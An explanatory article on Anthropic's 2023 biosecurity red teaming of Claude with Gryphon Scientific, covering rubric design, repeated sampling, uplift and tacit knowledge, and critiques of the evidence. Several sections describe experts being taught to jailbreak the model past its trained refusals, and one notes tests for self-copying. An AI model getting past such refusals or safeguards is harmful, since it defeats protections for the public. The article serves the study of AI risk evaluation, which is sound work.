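# Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity red teaming with Gryphon Scientific and other outside experts

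## Who took part, and what they set out to learn

In the first half of 2023, the AI company Anthropic hired outside biosecurity specialists, including the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a biological weapon. The company and the specialists spent more than 150 hours on the work over about six months. Anthropic published a short account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), on 26 July 2023, one day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a US Senate hearing of the same danger. The exercise gave lawmakers early evidence about AI and biological weapons. It was also a trial run for testing that Anthropic now does routinely. The company based its choice of chemical and biological safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, on such assessments.

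Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose as well as a profit motive, and it presents its safety research as part of that purpose in *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). Its Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Selected safety researchers had access to Claude from 2022, before it was on sale, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Claude 2 replaced Claude 1.3 on 11 July 2023, in the last weeks of the biosecurity project. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023) describes Claude 2 as a chatbot open to users in the United States and Britain, with a separate channel for businesses.

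### Why members of the public could not do the job

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. For example, a company about to sell an AI homework tutor for children might ask ten employees to spend an afternoon trying to make it swear, and then train it to avoid the responses they provoked.

Anthropic had already done red teaming on a large scale. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team recruited 324 Americans from two websites for casual online work and asked them to get an AI assistant to say obnoxious or harmful things. At each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of the conversation they scored their attempt from 0 (no success) to 4 (great success). Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The team collected 38,961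 attacks and released them all to other researchers.

The method works well enough for insults and slurs, because anybody can recognise them. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks by topic, discrimination and hate speech were the most common, and terrorism was among the rarer topics. But some workers had asked the assistant about explosives or illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the replies. This is a serious problem, because a language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A worker who knows no chemistry may give top marks to confident instructions that would produce nothing, or pass over a dull but correct sentence that contains the one thing a criminal was missing.

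The 2022 data show a milder form of the same problem. In 916 attacks, the workers tried to extract private information about people, and the assistant often gave them things like addresses. Some of the addresses appeared, when checked, not to be real or accurate. Other items, such as identity numbers, were so hard to check that the researchers filtered them out of the public data. Whether a laboratory procedure would work can't be looked up the way an address can, so judging it takes someone with the relevant knowledge.

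The judgements were unreliable even on everyday harms. Three reviewers rescored 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among the raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement. Collapsing the five-point scale into yes or no raised it to 0.49. Ganguli and colleagues called the overall agreement "poor to fair".

The format was also poorly suited to testing for weapons risks. Most conversations ran to four turns or fewer, and because workers were paid by the set, some reused a template and changed a word or two each time. In a technical field, a single alarming reply seldom makes a model dangerous. Anthropic wrote a year later that causing harm often means combining many pieces of accurate information. A virologist would have struggled to test for that in four turns.

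As a remedy, Ganguli and colleagues proposed having outside organisations that specialise in a field do the red teaming. About six months after their paper appeared, Anthropic went to such an organisation.

### Gryphon Scientific

Gryphon was a research and policy consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, that had worked for about two decades on biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, Pandora Report's archive of the firm's publications, lists government and commercial decision makers as clients and says the team has since moved to the consulting firm Deloitte.

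Gryphon Scientific's founder, Rocco Casagrande, is a former UN weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) calls him a biochemist, though his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is in experimental biology. Between December 2002 and March 2003, he took part in more than 50 inspections in Iraq and ran the UN's biological analysis laboratory there, according to *Rocco Casagrande*, a speaker's biography on VideoLectures. Before that, he led a team that built detectors for biological agents at a Boston biotechnology firm.

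The firm's best-known study for the US government concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts in order to understand it. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this work and asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to advise on what to do next. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) confirms that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then commissioned Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits independently. The contract was worth $1.1 million, and Gryphon's report, dated 8 December 2015, ran to 1,001 pages, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

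Gryphon's analysts covered laboratory accidents, attacks on laboratories, the misuse of published findings, and the benefits of the research. The work on published findings looks most like preparation for 2023, because the analysts had to judge what a malicious reader could do with scientific information already in print, and a chatbot trained on much of that information raises nearly the same question. Gryphon researchers had also studied how fast know-how spreads. In a 2019 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, which Pandora Report summarises, they estimated that a new biotechnology can come within reach of many people with modest skill and money less than four and a half years after its discovery.

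Other jobs were more practical. Officials used work by Mark Kazmierczak, a molecular biologist who joined the firm in 2010, to assess containment at a federal laboratory for animal diseases and to decide what to buy for the national stockpile of medicines, according to *Mark Kazmierczak, PhD*, a staff biography on the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's site.

For the AI work, Gryphon used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Casagrande (2023) describes them this way in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, which he prepared for one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums. They were hired because they could tell a correct answer from one that was only plausible.

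### The question they were asking

Anthropic said it wanted to establish a baseline for how much risk current models posed, and to develop a procedure it could repeat in biology and in other fields that bear on national security. It called the procedure "frontier threats red teaming" and used biology as the test case.

The work began with threat models, which are stated accounts of who might do harm, by what steps, and what they lack. For example, if a library puts a price list of its rare books online, it helps a student a good deal if he could slip a book into his bag but doesn't know which ones are valuable. The list doesn't help a crooked dealer who already knows their value but would be recognised at the door. So whether a piece of information is dangerous depends on who reads it and what that person was missing. For biology, Anthropic and its experts had to decide which kinds of information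 are dangerous, how they combine to do harm, and how accurate and how frequent a model's correct answers would have to be before they mattered. Gryphon turned its part of this into a rubric, a fixed set of questions for the model.

Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools, such as internet search. To take a harmless example, if a beginner fixes a bicycle's gears in 20 minutes with a chatbot, and a similar beginner takes 22 minutes with a search engine, the uplift is two minutes, however good the chatbot's explanation was. Anthropic later ran a similar experiment with harmless tasks, Project Fetch, published in November 2025, which looked at how much Claude helped the company's staff do complex tasks with a robot dog. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small studies in which the company compared how novices did on weapons-related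 tasks with and without a model.

In the 2023 red teaming, experts used a model and judged its output, which tests the model's knowledge. The project's larger question was uplift, but measuring that requires a second group of people working without the model. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain by doing and seldom write down. Someone who has read a book on pottery will still see their first pots collapse, because it takes practice to feel when the clay is about to give way. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes, thinks fears about chatbots underestimate this kind of knowledge. She told Semafor (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*,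 2023) that it matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile, and that a model cannot replace what people learn at the bench. A red team that only types questions can find out what a model is able to put into words, but it cannot observe anyone trying to use the answers.

### The order of events

- 22 August 2022: Anthropic publishes the crowdworker study, by the date on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page.
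- February 2023: Gryphon starts working with AI developers on biological misuse.
- 11 July 2023: Anthropic releases Claude 2.
- 21 July 2023: the White House announces voluntary commitments by AI companies, Anthropic among them, which include outside security testing for biosecurity risks.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei testifies in the Senate.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic publishes its post on the project.
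- 5 October 2023: Anthropic describes its outside testing in a letter to the British government.
- 15 November 2023: Semafor names Gryphon.
- 6 December 2023: Casagrande submits his statement to Schumer's forum.

Casagrande gives the February date for Gryphon's work with AI developers in general, so it may not apply exactly to the work with Anthropic. But he adds that Anthropic was the first to approach the firm, and counting back six months from Anthropic's post of 26 July gives late January, so the two accounts fit together well.

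### What is on the public record

The public record of this often-cited exercise is thin. It consists of Anthropic's post, Amodei's testimony, a sentence in the letter to the British government, Semafor's article and Casagrande's statement. Anthropic withheld the detailed findings, calling them highly sensitive, and Casagrande said only what he could share publicly. Outsiders have never had the questions or the model's answers, so they cannot reassess the results as they can with the 38,961 attacks from 2022. Ganguli and colleagues had warned that organisations have strong reasons not to share what red teaming finds, and that the problem would grow as models became more capable. There is a good reason for secrecy in biology, but it leaves readers relying on a company that was testing its own product and a contractor that it paid.

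Gryphon probably did most of the expert work, perhaps all of it, but no document from either party gives its share of the hours. The text of Anthropic's post credits only "top biosecurity experts", and Amodei named no firm in his testimony. Semafor reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon to spend the 150 hours, and cited the post as its source, probably because the post linked to Gryphon's website. The word "experts" has that link in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Frontier Threats Assessment (2023)*, but the copy dates from March 2026, so the link may have been added later. Anthropic's letter to the British government also suggests a single outside party. Its relevant part, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, mentions a contract with "a third party" to test the company's model for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor anything more about the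 findings.

The figure of 150 hours is imprecise, because Anthropic wrote that "we spent" the time with the experts, and it is unclear whether two people working together for an hour count as one hour or two. One person working full time would take about four weeks to work 150 hours. The crowdworkers of 2022 spent far longer, up to 3,900 hours if their conversations went at the pace that Ganguli and colleagues report.

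Anthropic also did not name the version of Claude that the experts tested, and its post refers only to "our model". The six months of work ended two weeks after Claude 2 came out, so the experts could have tested Claude 1.3, an older version, an early Claude 2, or several of these in turn. Casagrande's statement does not settle the question, because Gryphon had several developers as clients by December and he wrote about "frontier LLMs" as a group. A result in his statement may come from Claude or from another company's model.

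## How the experts tested Claude

Anthropic described its method in a short case study for *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outside experts and the company first agree on threat models, the barriers that keep people from doing harm, and diagnostic tasks to show whether a model can get someone past a barrier. The experts then question the model at length, and the company uses their findings to build safeguards and repeatable tests. Rocco Casagrande's statement to Schumer's forum adds most of the practical detail, such as how many questions Gryphon wrote and how often it asked them.

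### Deciding what would be dangerous

A week after his Senate testimony, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that various people had misunderstood the project. He said anyone can get a chatbot to say scary things about biology, but a search engine often gives the same information. He thought such demonstrations obscured the real danger. The experts had studied the "entire workflow" of an attack, a long process with many steps.

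Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told senators that the study had asked whether current AI systems could fill in some of the more difficult steps in producing a biological weapon. Some steps are easy to look up. Amodei called others "missing" because the information is scattered across many textbooks or appears in none of them. His example was knowing what to change when a lab procedure fails. This overlaps with tacit knowledge, though a model can supply only the part that somebody could put into words.

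A threat model helps the testers identify the steps that are hard to find information about. Without one, they might worry about ten pages of publicly available material and overlook two correct sentences about one of those steps.

Some steps also require more precise answers than others, so the experts had to judge which mistakes in an answer would ruin an attacker's result and which would make little difference.

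Anthropic has not published the levels of accuracy and frequency that it and the experts agreed on for this project. Rush (2023) wrote in *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, slides for a US intelligence research agency, that Gryphon was still developing "Red Lines" that autumn, meaning levels of capability at which a model's risk of enabling misuse would probably outweigh its benefits to science and society. Counting correct answers isn't enough to draw such a line, because an honest graduate student with a failed experiment wants much the same help as a malicious one. The experts who tested Claude in the first half of the year probably had no such agreed line.

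### Writing the rubric

Gryphon's rubric contained several dozen questions. Casagrande wrote that they covered critical gaps in knowledge along the entire technical path to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to using it.

A fixed list has advantages over free conversation. The crowdworkers of 2022 chose their own topics, so they produced plenty of hate speech and very little on terrorism. With a list, the experts could make sure they covered every stage, and they could later ask a different model the same questions and compare the results. The list also suited the threat models, because an attacker stuck at one stage is not helped by excellent answers about the others.

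But the rubric's questions helped the model in a way a novice's would not, because the people who wrote them knew exactly where an attacker would get stuck. A beginner often doesn't know what to ask, and may get a vague answer to a vague question even though the model would have answered the expert's version well. Casagrande expected users to get better at asking questions over time, partly by having the models suggest what to ask.

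OpenAI had taken a broader approach with its GPT-4 model than Anthropic, which spent its 150 hours on a single field. According to OpenAI's case study for the Frontier Model Forum, it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and ended up with 41, whose fields included law, education, economics and healthcare as well as chemistry and biological risk. OpenAI called the exercise useful for early insight but not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

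### Secure access and jailbreaks

Anthropic gave the experts a purpose-built secure interface to Claude, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on its public versions. One likely reason is that the experts might have lost their accounts on a public version for asking about biological weapons all day, which would have ended the test early. Another is that the questions themselves were sensitive, because a list of everything an attacker needs to find out is useful to an attacker even without the answers.

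Even without the monitoring, the version the experts tested must have kept at least some of its trained refusals. Anthropic trains its models to decline harmful requests, and it wrote in July 2023 that the experts "learned to converse with, jailbreak, and assess our model". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, so the experts would not have needed one if the model had answered everything.

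A refusal and a lack of knowledge can look the same on a score sheet. Anthropic had the same problem with a test of social bias. Its post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) describes how the company ran a standard bias test on its models and was pleased when some of them scored zero, meaning no bias. Then a colleague who had helped to create the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't. A biosecurity team that recorded every refusal as a wrong answer would similarly mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. The consequences would be worse, because someone might later find a way past the refusals.

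The jailbreaking could have skewed the results in either direction. Where the experts failed to get past a refusal, they would have underestimated what the model could do. But Anthropic says in its case study that it taught the experts how to jailbreak its models. A real attacker, who would not have had that training, might have got much less out of the same model, at least until someone else found a jailbreak and shared it.

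Earlier work with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had given Anthropic a good reason to teach the experts. The centre had tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as making copies of themselves. When Anthropic saw the final report, it realised that it could have helped the centre find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the centre's approach. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and Anthropic pointed out that most people who are good at it work for AI companies. A virologist who types plain questions into a chatbot may miss most of what it can do.

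Anthropic taught the experts how to question Claude, which made the testing somewhat less independent. Auditors, by contrast, usually keep their methods from the company under audit so that it can't prepare for them. There is no sign that Anthropic held anything back, but if its staff had known only weak jailbreaks, the experts would probably have found less, and readers would have no way to tell.

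Testing more than one version of a model can reduce the problem. OpenAI gave its experts early versions of GPT-4 and versions with safeguards under development. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (June 2024) describes a similar practice, in which outside testers might use the standard Claude, to look at risks in realistic conditions, or non-commercial versions with different safeguards, depending on the threat model.

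### Marking the answers

Casagrande described the answers that worried his team as useful, accurate and detailed. These are separate judgements, because an answer can be accurate but too general to act on, detailed but wrong, or accurate and detailed about something any attacker would already know. For questions about practical laboratory problems, Gryphon could draw on a colleague who had done postdoctoral research in a relevant laboratory and had dealt with such problems first-hand.

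The public accounts do not include the marking scale, the number of experts who marked each answer, or how often they agreed. The 2022 study published its agreement figures, which were low. Virologists probably agree on whether a fact is correct more often than members of the public agree on whether a joke is harmful, but virologists could still disagree about how much that fact would help an attacker.

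Gryphon's team asked every question at least ten times. A language model's word choices are partly random, so it can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A tester who asks once will probably get a wrong answer, and may record that the model can't answer the question. If she asks ten times, the chance of at least one right answer is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A patient attacker can also ask ten times, so the 65% figure is closer to the real risk.

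Asking each question repeatedly also helps distinguish between models with the same average score. One model might always be right on half of the rubric and always wrong on the other half, while another is right half of the time on every question. Both would score 50%, but an attacker using the first model would remain stuck on half of the steps however often he asked, while an attacker using the second would see a right answer to nearly every question if he kept trying.

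Ten tries measure a model's accuracy only roughly. If a model answers correctly five times out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the ten answers is correct, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. So the experts could show that a model was able to answer a question, but ten tries were too few to show that it was unable to. Casagrande reported that models answered questions accurately "at least sometimes" or "nearly always", and ten tries would hardly support anything more exact.

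Repeating a question doesn't show how a model's answer would change if someone phrased it differently. Anthropic found that trivial changes to a well-known multiple-choice test, such as writing (1) instead of (A), could move a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. Real users would word the rubric's questions in their own way and could get better or worse results than Gryphon did.

Even ten tries at each question meant a lot of reading. A rubric with 40 questions, for example, would produce 400 answers. If the experts spent half of their 150 hours marking them, they would have had about 11 minutes for each. Checking a long technical reply properly could easily take that long.

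### Putting the steps together

The threat models concerned chains of steps, and a model is much less likely to get a whole chain right than any single step. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, someone who asks once per step and follows whatever answer comes back will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Amodei said in his interview with Patel that the models sometimes made things up even on steps they could do, and that this was "the thing that's keeping us safe".

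If the same person gets ten tries at each step with the same model, the chance that at least one answer to a given step is right rises to 99.9%. If he can also recognise a right answer when he sees one, his chance of getting through all ten steps is about 99%.

The table gives the same sums for other invented levels of accuracy. They all assume that each try is independent of the others.

| Chance that one answer is right | At least one right answer in ten tries | Ten steps, one try each | Ten steps, ten tries each, if the user recognises right answers |
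|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% | 65% | practically zero | 1.4% |
| 30% | 97% | practically zero | 75% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% | practically 100% |

Almost all of the change in the last column comes between 10% and 30%. A tester who only asked whether a model could get a user through the whole task would see repeated failure and then, perhaps with the next model, success most of the time. Testers who also score single questions can see the improvement earlier. When Patel suggested that a model might go from being right one time in 100 to one time in ten, Amodei said "Exactly", and compared it to the way earlier models had learned arithmetic. In the table, that change would hardly affect the chance of finishing all ten steps, but it would raise the chance of finding one right answer in ten tries from 10% to 65%.

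The 99% figure depends on the user recognising a correct answer, which is doubtful for a novice. The experts in the red teaming could read ten replies and pick out the correct one because they already knew the subject. A novice sees ten confident replies that disagree with each other. If he picks one at random at each step, the extra tries don't help, and his chance of getting through all ten steps falls back to 0.1%. If he picks correctly 80% of the time whenever there is a right answer to find, his chance is about 11%.

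He could improve his odds in three ways. He could take the model's most common answer, which works well if its mistakes vary from one reply to the next. It fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, as models do when an error is common in their training text. He could look each answer up, but the most valuable answers are hard to look up. Or he could try each one out in practice. That takes time and materials, and when an experiment fails, a beginner can't easily tell whether the instructions were wrong or he made a mistake following them. A trained scientist often could, because of the tacit knowledge Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

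The same model could be nearly useless to a complete beginner but a real help to someone with a few years of laboratory training, who can spot most of the bad answers. The rubric measured how often the model answered correctly, but not how often a novice would recognize a correct answer.

### Comparing Claude with its predecessors

Gryphon and the developers also tried to find out how fast the models were improving. They tested versions that, in Casagrande's words, "simulated the performance" of models from several months or a year before the study, and found them significantly worse at answering the questions. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had looked back at previous models to see the trend.

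Casagrande did not explain how the developers simulated an older model. They could have used smaller models, or copies saved at an earlier stage of training. Using smaller models would fit with Anthropic's remark in July 2023 that it had found signs of models becoming more capable as they got larger. Either method would only approximate what customers had used a year earlier, because companies also change how they train a model to converse and what they train it to refuse. If the simulated older model gave fewer good answers because it was worse at following instructions, the comparison would exaggerate the gap in biology knowledge between it and the newer model.

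This test involved "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times". The phrase could mean that Gryphon and the developers asked each question 10,000 times, for at least 130,000 answers, or that they asked 10,000 questions in total, for fewer than 800 tries each. Either way, a computer probably did most of the marking. At one minute per answer, an expert would need more than 160 hours to mark even 10,000 answers, which is longer than the whole project with Anthropic.

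Large numbers of tries are useful because weak models are rarely right. A model might answer a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, and its successor once in 100. If a tester asks each model ten times, the older one will almost certainly get nothing right, and the newer one will get nothing right about 90% of the time, so the tester will usually miss the tenfold improvement. With 10,000 tries each, the tester can expect about ten right answers from the older model and about 100 from the newer one.

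A large sample also makes a failure more informative. Zero right answers in 10,000 tries is consistent with a true rate of at most 0.03%, compared with 26% for ten tries. If Casagrande's phrase instead means somewhat under 800 tries per question, the limit would be about 0.4%, still far lower than for ten tries.

Any forecast from these data assumes that the trend continues, because two or three data points can show a trend's direction but not whether it will change. Gryphon still meant to use its questions for prediction. Rush described panels of questions, on biology in general as well as biological warfare, for assessing models' current abilities and predicting future ones. The general questions have a practical advantage because a model has less reason to refuse them.

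### From expert judgement to automatic tests

Anthropic could not hire virologists for six months every time it trained a new model, so an important goal of the work was to build automated tests from the experts' knowledge. In July 2023, Anthropic reported that it had developed quantitative evaluations of the model's capabilities.

A year later, Anthropic described the general process. Experts start with a threat model and improvise different approaches. As they learn more about the problem, they settle on a standard way of asking. Anthropic then uses a language model to write hundreds or thousands of variations on their prompts, which allows broader testing in much less time. The variations also help show whether a model's good answers depend on a particular wording of the question.

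Grading answers is harder to automate than asking questions. A computer can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but free-form answers need a judge, and a language model used as the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked on such a grader at RAND, a research institute, in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study, and they listed the order of steps and clarity among the difficulties in writing rubrics for it. A correct instruction may be useless if it comes too late in the sequence, and a rubric that only lists the facts to look for would miss this.

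Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. The model may then repeat the answers without being able to do anything else, which Anthropic compared to students seeing an exam beforehand. Keeping a biosecurity rubric secret protects it from such leaks as well as from attackers, but it also prevents other laboratories from using the test or checking it for mistakes. Anthropic had found mislabelled and unanswerable questions even in one of the most widely used public tests.

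SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for AI companies, still uses rubrics to mark open questions, alongside multiple-choice questions. Automation has not replaced the experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's safety case for its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of the company's conclusion depended on how the model had performed in red teaming by experts and non-experts.

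### Looking beyond weapons

The rubric covered only the path to a biological weapon, but biology can be used to do harm in other ways. Anthropic commissioned Gryphon again to identify them, so that it could train its models not to help with those. Casagrande wrote that Gryphon held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. Gryphon asked them which kinds of misuse they thought most dangerous, which gaps in knowledge currently prevent such misuse, and which of those gaps a future model might fill.

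The experts also applied the questions of a threat model to a much wider range of threats, including damage to an ecosystem, harm to the quality of life of an ethnic minority, and attacks on the parts of the economy that depend on biology. They considered people who want to break into or disrupt a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens, and people who want to reconstruct the redacted parts of a sensitive scientific document.

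A safeguard that checks only for mentions of weapons would miss several of these. Someone asking about a laboratory's daily routine might not mention biology. Someone trying to fill in a redacted passage might ask a series of ordinary, individually harmless technical questions and combine the answers. Casagrande said the aim was to keep people from viewing AI safety too narrowly and to make systems for preventing misuse broad enough.

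The workshops collected opinions about possible harms and did not test any model. The twenty experts could have missed some harms, and because biosecurity experts spend their careers thinking about the worst cases, some scenarios on their list may be very unlikely. Unlikely scenarios matter less when the list is used to train a model to refuse, provided that the model still answers the many honest ecologists and laboratory managers who ask about the same subjects.

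### What made the work difficult

Anthropic's October 2023 post describes six kinds of testing in order of difficulty. Red teaming by national security experts comes fourth, after multiple-choice tests, public collections of tests and testing by crowdworkers. It is difficult partly because the risks are complicated, the knowledge is specialised and very sensitive, and the results depend on how people might cause harm in the real world, which is hard to reproduce in a chat window.

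Anthropic found that some of the work needed testers with security clearances because of the information involved. But people with clearances may not be free to share their findings outside classified settings. An expert could discover that a model gives out dangerous information and be unable to tell the engineers what to fix.

Testers might also be in legal trouble if a model they prompted produced information that the government controls, even though they were trying to find out whether it could. Anthropic asked policymakers for a legal safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies and outside testers who do this work in good faith. It also wanted a protocol for sharing sensitive findings between laboratories.

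Anthropic also called red teaming "more art than science". Two good teams could test the same model and reach different conclusions because one was better at jailbreaks or had thought of better questions. Eight months later, in June 2024, Anthropic wrote that developers might use different techniques for the same threat model, or apply the same technique differently, which made it hard to compare the safety of their systems. It also wrote that it did most of its red teaming in English and from the perspective of people in the United States.

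In the same post, the company weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each method. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) summarised them for *Fortune*. Specialists who study one threat in depth can find subtle problems that others would miss. But their work is narrow and hard to scale up, and it often finds isolated failures that are difficult to fix and are weak evidence of how safe the model will be in most real use. Gryphon's rubric avoided some of these problems because it covered a whole path and the team asked every question repeatedly. But it was still one firm's list of questions about one field, and the people asking them already knew the answers.

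## What Anthropic and Gryphon reported, and what the evidence could support

Anthropic's main finding was that its models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". In July 2023, it wrote that this happened frequently in some of the areas the experts studied, but not in most. The company didn't name the areas or explain what it counted as frequent.

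Casagrande sounded more worried when he wrote five months later. He reported that models could give useful information about every step towards a biological weapon. They answered almost all of Gryphon's questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones accurately nearly every time. He was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable they were.

Both accounts could describe the same results. For example, a model might answer eight of a rubric's 40 questions correctly 95% of the time, 30 of them 15% of the time, and the last two never. It could answer 38 of the 40 questions at least sometimes, which sounds like near-mastery, but only about 30% of its answers would be right, and on most questions it would rarely give a good answer. Neither Anthropic nor Gryphon published the figures that would show whether the real results looked like this. Some of Casagrande's results may also have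 come from other companies' models that were better than Claude.

Casagrande was more specific than Anthropic about who might benefit. He said an experienced scientist could get help with parts of the process that scientific training doesn't cover, while someone with less training could get help with early choices and with laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. The colleague who had worked in a relevant laboratory found that models could troubleshoot that laboratory's common problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

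The findings about progress were vaguer. Anthropic saw signs that larger models were more capable, and it offered the opinion that its models would improve once they could use tools, meaning other software that a model can operate. Casagrande reported that earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer the questions, but he gave no percentages, and "significantly" could mean either statistically significant or large. If Gryphon and the developers asked each version a question 10,000 times, a fall from 50% to 48% correct would be statistically significant, though no attacker would notice it. Casagrande probably meant a large difference, since he went on to predict that the next generation would make far fewer mistakes.

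Anthropic thought that models without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet, and could also let them do things they otherwise couldn't. The second effect is more worrying because it increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. Anthropic judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks could become real in two to three years, rather than five or more.

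### The steps from good answers to danger

Anthropic did not set out its reasoning for the two-to-three-year forecast step by step, but the forecast seems to need four premises:

1. Models will supply knowledge that attackers lack and can't easily get elsewhere.
2. The lack of that knowledge is what stops them.
3. Models will keep improving at something like the pace Anthropic had seen.
4. Safeguards will not keep up.

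The red teaming gave good evidence of what the models knew and some evidence of how fast they were improving. Anthropic also used it to try out safeguards. The red teaming could not show what stops attackers, because nobody in the project was trying to carry out any part of an attack. The experts had to judge that from what they already believed about biological weapons.

In August 2023, Amodei told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that there was a substantial risk of models reaching the danger point in two or three years, but that he wouldn't put it at 100%: "It could be 50-50." He was estimating whether models would become dangerous by then, not whether anybody would use one in an attack.

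For all four premises to have even a 50% chance of being true together, each would have to be about 84% likely given the ones before it, assuming they were equally likely (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Someone who thought the first, third and fourth were 90% likely but the second only 30% likely would put the chance of all four at about 22%. So a reader could accept everything the experts found about Claude and still disagree with Amodei by a wide margin, because of a premise that the tests did not address.

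### Whether the model adds anything to the internet

Anthropic claimed that a model could help someone more than the internet does, but the 2023 project tested only the model. It called the comparison with a search engine "a very important experiment" but had not yet run it. Anthropic's claim was therefore a judgement, and the post worded it as one ("we think").

A model can improve a great deal without adding anything to what a person could find by searching. Suppose a patient person with a search engine can answer 60 of 100 questions. A model that answers 50 of those 60 saves that person time but provides no answers they couldn't have found. If its successor answers 80, including 25 that the person couldn't answer with the search engine, the uplift is large. A tester could use a rubric to score the models at 50 and 80, but without trying the search engine, the tester wouldn't know how many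 of the extra answers a searcher could have found.

The experts' knowledge partly made up for this. The team was clearly trying to separate the steps that are easy to look up from the ones that are not. Biologists with decades of experience have a good idea of what is in the textbooks, but they may be less aware of what a determined outsider could find in theses, forums and videos in a few weeks, since they have seldom needed to learn their subject that way.

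In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous technology blogger 1a3orn (2023) criticized this gap, among other problems. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models could be too dangerous to open-source, meaning to release for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn proposed a "principle of substitution": evidence that a model is dangerous must show that it provides information people can't easily get by other means. Most of the cited work failed this test. In one frequently cited experiment, students used chatbots to look for dangerous information, but no comparison group used only a search engine.

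The blogger 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence available but still a poor basis for law. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant, whether a model would still speed up someone who had textbooks and journal subscriptions as well as the internet, and whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. Anthropic did not answer these questions in its post. 1a3orn called the statements "more than zero evidence", which seems about right.

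The review by the blogger 1a3orn also gives an example of others describing Anthropic's findings in stronger terms than Anthropic had used. According to the review, the policy paper said that red teaming on Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk". Anthropic had not said that the experts tested Claude 2, and it had said the effects on an attacker were probably small. The policy paper did quote that more cautious passage elsewhere.

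Some readers thought the principle of substitution was too strict. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that a person can learn online how to build a web application, but this takes hours, while a chatbot will simply build it. A tool that only saves time can still matter if most people would otherwise give up. The objection is fair, but it makes the missing experiment more important, because researchers can measure how much time a tool saves.

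Casagrande conceded that the red teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine "or even a library". He called the lack of sufficiently large comparisons a major shortcoming of Gryphon's work so far. By then his firm had helped RAND with a small early trial, but the July forecast had been made without such a trial.

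### Whether knowledge is what stops attackers

Amodei told the Senate that missing knowledge was "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks", as Fox News reported. If other things also keep us safe, supplying that knowledge might change little.

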